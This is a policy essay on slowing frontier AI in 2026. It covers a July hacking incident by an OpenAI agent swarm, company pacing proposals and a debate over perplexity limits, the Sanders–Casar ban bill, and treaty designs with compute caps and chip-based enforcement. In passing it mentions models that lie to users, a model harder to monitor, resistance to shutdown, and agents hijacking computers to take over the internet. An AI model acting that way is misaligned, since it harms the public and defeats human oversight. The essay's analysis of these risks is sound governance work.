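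The incident may have had a larger effect on what people were willing to propose than on what companies did to their own training. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and he discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support international limits on the speed of AI development. By 10 August members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. On the day OpenAI released Astra, two lawmakers introduced a bill to pause AI development, though Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) calls the bill largely symbolic. A few days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that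 racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The incident explains only part of this. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, nearly seven weeks earlier, and its April disclosure of what the Mythos model could do had already alarmed the US government. Proposals are also easy to withdraw. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* notes that Anthropic had once agreed to pause if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that commitment in February. The short delay has already happened, but the larger effect is still a forecast, which is reasonable only if some of these proposals become binding.

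### The warning-shot argument

The day after the disclosure, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* whether the incident would finally lead to regulation. People who put their hopes in warning shots expect weaker AI systems to misbehave in public, and do only bearable harm, before any system causes a catastrophe. They expect the people in charge to then take seriously a danger they had dismissed, and to restrain development before anyone builds a system that nobody can control.

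The July incident fits the first half of this story. A system misbehaved, the public found out, and leaders of the companies involved said the incident had changed their minds or strengthened their fears. The restraint that followed was brief and limited to the companies that chose it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take more than one company's temporary pause.

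Tan's model of the race predicts roughly this outcome, since a small disaster does not reduce the reward for coming first. The game with a shared disaster gives more reason for hope, because a frightening incident could lead each side to expect restraint from the other, especially if rivals sign the same letter. Four companies launching models in the same week would tend to weaken that expectation.

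A warning shot can also lead to repairs instead of restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic both traced part of the problem to faults in training and security that they could work on, and each repair made it easier to justify continuing development. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, thought OpenAI's August measures would probably stop the current generation of agents from doing harm if the company implemented them well. He was less sure how it would keep up as models improved. If developers get better at preventing visible failures than at removing their causes, there will be fewer warnings before a serious failure. This may have begun, since Astra behaved better in tests and was harder to monitor.

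### What a worse incident might do

The events of summer 2026 showed that a leading company can stop important training runs soon after an incident without waiting for its rivals, but that embarrassment and stolen access are not enough to keep the runs stopped. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. These add little evidence about whether incidents can halt development, because none was much more or less severe than the July incident.

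An incident that killed people would differ in kind from the July one, and the response might not grow in proportion. In July the companies decided for themselves what to stop and when to restart. After deaths, prosecutors, courts, insurers and frightened voters would have a say, and few of them would lose anything if the company fell behind. Public opinion might turn against AI, as it turned against nuclear power after a disaster. But a government might also decide that it had to control such a powerful technology before anyone else did, and speed up development. Nobody can tell from one mild case which of these would happen, and a far larger disaster might leave nobody able to respond.

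It is also too early to say that governments have failed to respond. By December 2026, less than five months had passed since the disclosure, and governments have usually needed longer than that to agree on limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after Hiroshima. An AI treaty that took as long would arrive in 2051, but Erdil, one of the more cautious forecasters, thinks full automation is more likely than not by 2040.

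## Company proposals to slow the frontier in 2026

While governments were still deciding how to respond to the July incident, AI companies and their employees were proposing ways to slow themselves down. The companies had ignored a similar request made in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

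The letter caused no visible delay. No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk launched his own AI company less than four months later, and within about a year Google and Anthropic had both released models that they presented as better than GPT-4.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra months. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying how such systems might escape control to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

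That explains why safety experiments could wait, but it is a weaker argument against the pause as a whole. Laws, inspection methods and agreements between rivals take years to prepare, and nobody needed a powerful model to start on them. People inside the companies asked largely for these things when they began asking for help in 2026.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of AI companies published a letter called Pacing the Frontier. They wanted the US government to support international work on the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*), meaning AI research done by AI. The signatories wanted tools for slowing down in case it ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and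 Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the letter was not binding and set no limit on the pace of development.

The letter drew unusual support for a request of this kind. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies that build frontier models. By the next day there were 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By 2 August, Willison (2026) reported 1,324. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

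Employees had reason to turn to a government if none of their companies could slow down alone without falling behind. Axios described the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, and Altman said on a podcast that they might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training for weeks that summer without waiting for the other, which suggests that companies can slow down briefly on their own but would find it difficult to do so for longer.

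Preparing tools requires little of a company, which may be one reason the letter was so easy to endorse. Outsiders who examined it were cautiously favourable. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* found good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less certainty about how much this would speed up capabilities or how severe the risks would be. It still recommended some preparation, partly because a political backlash might otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

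### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He had come to favour slowing down because AI had played a growing part in building its successors since the summer, and because of the July incident. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they had done so, not that they should stop training models.

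Amodei would first place outside evaluators inside each leading company, with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic already publishes risk reports hundreds of pages long, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". METR's study at Anthropic showed what such access can reveal, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence before the public saw it.

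In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

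Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, points out that only the first of these steps is a commitment and the rest are requests to other people. The first step also does not slow AI development by itself. In the earlier game, evaluators raise *p*, the chance of catching a company that breaks its word, but they cannot impose the penalty *F*. In September, they also had no speed limit to enforce.

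### A law, a wait and a late training run

Amodei went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law built on five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
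- **A speed limit.** Companies would have to stop short of full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human involvement or understanding.
- **Pacing.** Capabilities could pass certain thresholds only if safety and security had improved to match.

The government could also block the release, training or internal use of a model that put the public at unacceptable risk. Such a law would bind every frontier developer in the United States, willing or not, and add the penalty missing from the September plan. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Congress has not passed a law of this kind.

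The speed limit would be a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It binds only Anthropic, which can drop it at any time.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The delay, from November to January, is meant to give the company time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals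 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. That makes it better evidence than the summer's pauses that a company will delay training voluntarily, but outsiders cannot check when the run would otherwise have begun.

The late training run may slow AI progress by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, uses a model of AI development to estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, and the run can use whatever they discover before it starts.

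Repeating the wait with every model slows progress more. In Lifland's model, a 14-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are the middle values of wide ranges. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A company might instead argue that none of its small upgrades was a "significantly" better model, and so never wait.

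### What a fixed wait does to fast growth

If AI capability followed Solomonoff's sequence from the growth models, its doublings would take 24 months, 12, 6 and so on, and all of them would fit into four years. If developers also had to wait a fixed time after each doubling before building on it, and no useful work happened during the wait, the wait would matter more as progress sped up, because it would stay the same length while the doublings got shorter.

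| Wait after each doubling | Doublings in five years | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 4.0 years |
| 14 days | 26 | 4.4 years |
| 60 days | 6 | 5.6 years |
| 90 days | 4 | 6.5 years |

With the 14-day wait, the doublings take almost exactly four of the five years, which leaves a year, enough for 26 waits (364 days). With the 90-day wait, the first four doublings take 45 months and their waits another 12, so the fifth is not ready until just after the five years end.

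Like any fixed delay, these waits rule out a finite-time singularity, but growth can still be extremely fast. Late in the sequence, when each doubling takes almost no time, the 14-day wait allows about 26 doublings a year, which multiplies capability by 67 million. The 90-day wait allows about four, a sixteenfold gain. If superintelligence required a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, the 14-day waits would delay it by less than five months in total and the 90-day waits by about two and a half years.

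Both figures hold only if every developer waits. After 47 months, a developer that ignored the rule would have completed five doublings, compared with two for a developer that observed the 90-day wait. The first would be eight times as capable as the second and less than a month from its next doubling. A wait that binds only some developers therefore does little to delay superintelligence and may determine who builds it.

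The example also exaggerates the effect of waiting, because researchers can keep working with the previous model until the new one is available. Lifland's model accounts for this, which helps explain why its delays are so short.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules had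 to be shared so that cautious companies would not be left behind.

They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and that every leading company should make the same commitment. Amodei makes a similar promise in his second essay, saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Both companies have named a condition under which they would stop permanently. But each would judge for itself whether the condition applied, and neither promise binds anyone else.

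OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, as Pachocki (2026) had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gives a probability *q* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *q*. Its perplexity is *e* raised to its average loss over a long text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

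On OpenAI's main test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (about 2.5), according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits along this scale, combined with other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

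A limit on perplexity has one advantage over a limit on training compute, which weakens as algorithms become more efficient. A perplexity limit applies to the result of training, so a company that found a better method would reach the limit sooner. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers perplexity to compute for roughly this reason.

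The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. As Constantin notes, OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is harsh but fair to the text as written, since a company could accept the proposal in full without changing any of its plans.

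### The dispute over perplexity

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of a shared measure and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining and leaves out the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives Kaplan's best example. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability.

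Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A pretraining limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. It would restrict much more today, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, those with the same perplexity became more capable about 52 per cent as fast as the best models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown may be smaller, since companies would move money and researchers into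 methods the cap didn't restrict. Kaplan expects them to rely more on reinforcement learning, and warns that this may be more dangerous.

A company could also change its score without changing its model's abilities, because loss depends on how the developer divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's losses on a file of computer code add up to 900. If the file contains 1,200 tokens, the average loss is 0.75. Now suppose the developer switches to longer tokens, so that the file contains only 1,000, and trains a new model that predicts the file equally well. The new model's average loss is 0.90, which would place it at roughly the level of GPT-4 instead of the level of OpenAI's mathematical breakthrough.

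Inspectors could correct for this by measuring loss per character of text. A harder problem is that each company tests its models on its own private code, so scores from different companies are not comparable. Outsiders could fix this by testing every model on the same secret text, but they would need the sort of access that Amodei wants for evaluators. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan raised the idea of embedded evaluators in his reply, while OpenAI's two statements contain no outside checks.

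Even an honest score would not show where to set the limit. Responding to OpenAI's figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's range of 0.70 to 0.68 is an informed guess about where the next important abilities will appear. If they appeared at 0.73 instead, a limit at 0.70 would come too late.

### Too weak, or too costly

Many people who fear superintelligence think these proposals are far too modest. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, raised the slower speed from 50 to 85. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody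 can stop, six waits of 14 days would give humanity 84 more days. That figure is correct only if no progress happens during a wait, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the 60- to 90-day wait until its rivals have to do the same. He wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. This would be an exception to Vinge's rule, but one company's stop would not prevent superintelligence while others continued. Its effect would depend on whether it changed the minds of rivals or governments.

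Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic's strategy. Amodei believes in a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts responsible practices and its competitors copy them, partly because job candidates ask for them. This works best if the responsible company is in the lead. Mowshowitz replies that by racing for the lead, Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence too. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks spreading them does little to make up for a faster race.

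Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Scientific American reported on sceptics who saw Anthropic's earlier talk of a slowdown as business strategy, and quoted Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, as saying that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train". Critics also commonly charge that large companies want rules that small ones cannot afford to follow. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. The charge is less convincing here because the proposed wait would mainly affect the leading companies, including Anthropic. Even a selfish motive would not shorten a waiting period, though it might make the company quicker to abandon one that began to hurt its business.

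The opposite objection is that slowing down sacrifices lives and lets a rival take the lead. Amodei takes this seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports bills to restrict China's access to chips.

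Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland's model is right, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set American companies back roughly 3.5 to 5 months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. A six-month lead would shrink to between 1 and 2.5 months. The proposed law probably would not put China ahead by itself, but a wait two or three times as long might.

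Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than any American lead would allow. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

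## A ban on superintelligence by law or treaty

The waiting periods and capability limits that AI companies proposed in 2026 would slow development but let it continue. Other people want governments to forbid superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that tens of thousands of people signed the statement.

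Unlike the 2023 open letter, the statement gave no date and named no existing model. That made it easier to sign, because a company could agree with it and keep training models until someone decided that the next one was too close to superintelligence. The signatories asked for a delay, not a permanent stop, but the delay could be very long because nobody knows how scientists would reach a consensus about the safety of superintelligence while building it is prohibited.

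### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further on 3 September 2026, announcing a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to hold AI companies to their past promises to stop when their technology advanced faster than their safeguards.

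*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises a bill under which nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence. Work on advanced AI would stop until a new federal department had written safety rules and begun to review models. The department would monitor the most capable systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the state dissolves them. The US government would also have to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence in other countries.

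The bill defines superintelligence far more broadly than usual. Its definition includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a common term for roughly human-level AI. If Brockman was right, the bill could have outlawed Astra.

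Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design biological weapons. Scher and colleagues note that current models lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts, so this clause, read strictly, might also cover models in daily use.

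A wide definition does have a practical purpose. Nobody can tell before training exactly what a model will be able to do, so a law that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late. Someone who had built a superintelligence and controlled it would have little reason to fear prison, and a court could do nothing about one that had escaped control. Penalties would deter people only if inspectors could find the work before it succeeded. But a definition that includes popular products gives their makers and users a reason to oppose the law.

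The bill has some support inside the industry. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants Congress to act, praised the sponsors but preferred a more measured approach. Casar acknowledged that some people object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

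The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in November, which made strong AI legislation much more likely, according to the newsletter Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Such legislation would still need President Trump's signature, and he told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). If he vetoed a ban, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

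Many Democrats may also prefer milder rules, since Sanders and Casar speak for the party's progressive wing. A ban therefore looks unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless a much worse incident changes minds. Even if a "permanent" ban passed, a later Congress could repeal it, and it would bind only people and companies within reach of American law.

### How an international ban would work

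A worldwide ban would need limits that inspectors can check. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't measure intelligence from outside it. The number of chips, their speed and their running time determine the maximum training compute.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes that governments limit the computation used for AI. They would forbid anyone to use more than 10²⁷ operations on an AI system, counting both training and use, or to run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. About 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, can together reach that speed. Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ operations.

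Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into the chips. Each would hold a secret key for signing messages, as many phones already do. A licensing body could require a chip to get regular permission to keep working, and switch it off by withholding that permission. It could also limit the size of clusters by controlling which chips can connect to each other, and check where a chip is by timing its replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Aguirre thinks a handful of chip companies could run such a scheme without mass surveillance.

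Aguirre's cap is generous. No model had reached it when he proposed it, and by Kaplan's account most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of the training compute it allows. Aguirre meant the cap to prevent runaway superintelligence and doubted that it would stop human-level AI. To stop that, he relied mainly on liability. Anyone who made a highly capable, general and autonomous system would have to pay for the harm it did, even if they were not at fault, and executives might face criminal charges. This could well deter companies but would do little to deter a government with a secret project.

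Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a complete treaty with a cap a thousand times lower, at 10²⁴ operations. That is slightly less compute than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, one of the better models of 2025. Anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to submit the code and data, use only approved methods, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

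Within 120 days, every member country would have to register all clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move them to declared sites. Inspectors would watch these sites with cameras and power meters, and could rerun some of the declared work to check that the owners had described it honestly. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unregistered cluster would not be very dangerous at first.

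The United States and China would start as the only members of the executive council, and each would have a veto. If one country suspected another of hiding a data centre, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so as drafted, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Russia kept foreigners out of its military biology laboratories for years in much the same way. Vetoing an inspection would at least look suspicious, and both countries would keep watching each other through satellites, spies and whistleblowers. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers.

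As a last resort, if sanctions fail, the draft treaty lets a member sabotage or bomb data centres used to develop superintelligence, even in countries that never signed, and the other members agree not to retaliate. This threat is credible against a small country but much less so against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons and together have most of the computers.

A country could also leave the treaty openly and restart its largest clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned all AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke away might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI systems. Because the chips would remain, a country that left could move quickly, and the others would have little time to intervene.

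The draft treaty sets no end date. Its limits would stay in place until researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and governments had dealt with other dangers, which might take decades. So even if the treaty worked as intended, it would delay superintelligence rather than prevent it permanently.

### How a cap on compute erodes

Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations today and the cap is 10²⁴. To train it legally, developers would have to make training a hundred times more efficient. If efficiency multiplies by *g* each year, this takes ln 100 / ln *g* years. The table also shows how long the largest unregistered cluster, 16 H100s, would need to train the same model after five years of such progress. With today's methods, the cluster would need 200 years.

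| Efficiency gain per year | Years until the cap admits the model | Training time on 16 H100s after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 | 6 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 | 10 months |
| Sixfold | 2.6 | 9 days |

The sixfold rate is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. To estimate how much capability extra computing adds on its own, they compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, each trained with a single method. They attributed the rest of the improvement in the best models to better methods. The results differed widely between the three families, so the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year. At fiftyfold, the model would fit under the cap after 14 months.

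Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain, based on an older study. Progress under a ban might be slower than any of these estimates, because researchers could no longer run large experiments. Ho and colleagues also warn that the gains may depend on model size, in which case rates measured on the largest models may not apply below the cap.

The cap could admit today's best model and still keep out superintelligence. Nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would need, but if it took 10²⁸ operations with today's methods, to pick a number for illustration, the cap would keep it out for about five years at the sixfold rate and 13 at the twofold rate. A cap on training alone also misses the gains from running a finished model for longer on a problem. Aguirre's limits cover this because they count the computing a model uses in operation.

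Governments could keep lowering the cap as methods improved. At the sixfold rate, the cap would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations after five years, which a single H100 can perform in a day and a half. Inspectors would then have to watch individual chips, and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. Aguirre also admits that caps will get harder to maintain, but he values the extra time they would provide.

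### Limits on research

To slow this erosion, the draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods, better AI chips, and ways of training a large model across many small clusters. Researchers could still work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars. Governments would interview AI researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations.

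The drafters call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make a ban last. They say progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold on its own, as much as two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who expected steady progress would have no warning of such a jump.

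Scher and colleagues think the most important researchers could be tracked, since the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. However, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach without anyone noticing. Carlsmith adds that undetected research of this kind makes every other failure of enforcement worse, because each chip that escapes control becomes more useful as methods improve.

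AI systems can also do the research that a ban would forbid. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet do much to bring superintelligence closer, so controlling training was enough. A year later, Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development, by the company's estimate. A ban that began now would have to control what existing models work on as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues had warned that this would require much more intrusive monitoring and might be impossible.

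Another objection is that a research ban might stop the work that could justify lifting it. Carlsmith distinguishes halting progress, which he calls "red-lighting", from a system that also allows safety research and approves further steps once they are safe enough. This kind of system is harder to set up between rivals, since international evaluators would probably need to see each country's most valuable methods. If those methods leaked, they would help the countries the evaluators were meant to restrain.

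The ban would also restrict what people may say. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing the principle of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether that law violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing machine-learning research would affect far more people than the nuclear law does. Scher and colleagues reply to critics who fear authoritarian abuse that, without a ban, perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good reason to fear the race to build one, but it doesn't make the powers needed for a ban less open to abuse.

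felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, suggests limiting the computing that companies may use for their own research instead. Inspectors could check this more easily than they could check ideas, and it would leave people free to think and publish. How well it worked would depend on how much researchers can achieve without experiments, which the growth models leave unsettled.

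### The United States and China

Vinge argued that a ban would only ensure that someone else built superintelligence first. If the United States stopped alone, that would most likely be China. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months. But after catching up with the models of 2026, Chinese developers would still have to make the remaining advances toward superintelligence themselves, with fewer of the best chips and no newer American models to learn from.

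Suppose, for example, that American companies are four years from superintelligence and Chinese companies are nine months behind. If the Americans stop and the Chinese continue at the same pace, superintelligence arrives nine months late. If the Chinese advance at half that pace without the Americans, they need nine and a half years, and it arrives five and a half years late. In both cases Vinge is right that someone else gets there, though the delay could be much longer than the Americans' lead.

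Scher and colleagues expect that if both countries stopped, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. That developer would still need large numbers of advanced chips, and the two governments could do a lot to prevent it from getting them. The treaty's success would therefore depend mainly on whether Washington and Beijing wanted it.

The leaders of the United States and China met twice in the autumn of 2026. In September, the week of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States meant to stay ahead, according to Roll Call. Sanders urged Trump to seek a ban with Xi, and Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement on basic inspections. After the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according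 to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

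None of these commitments limits what either country may build, so both governments could keep them all and still race to superintelligence. An incident channel might stop an accident from turning into a war, and a rule about military decisions restricts how armed forces use AI. The talks do give the two governments a place to negotiate inspections, which they would need before any ban.

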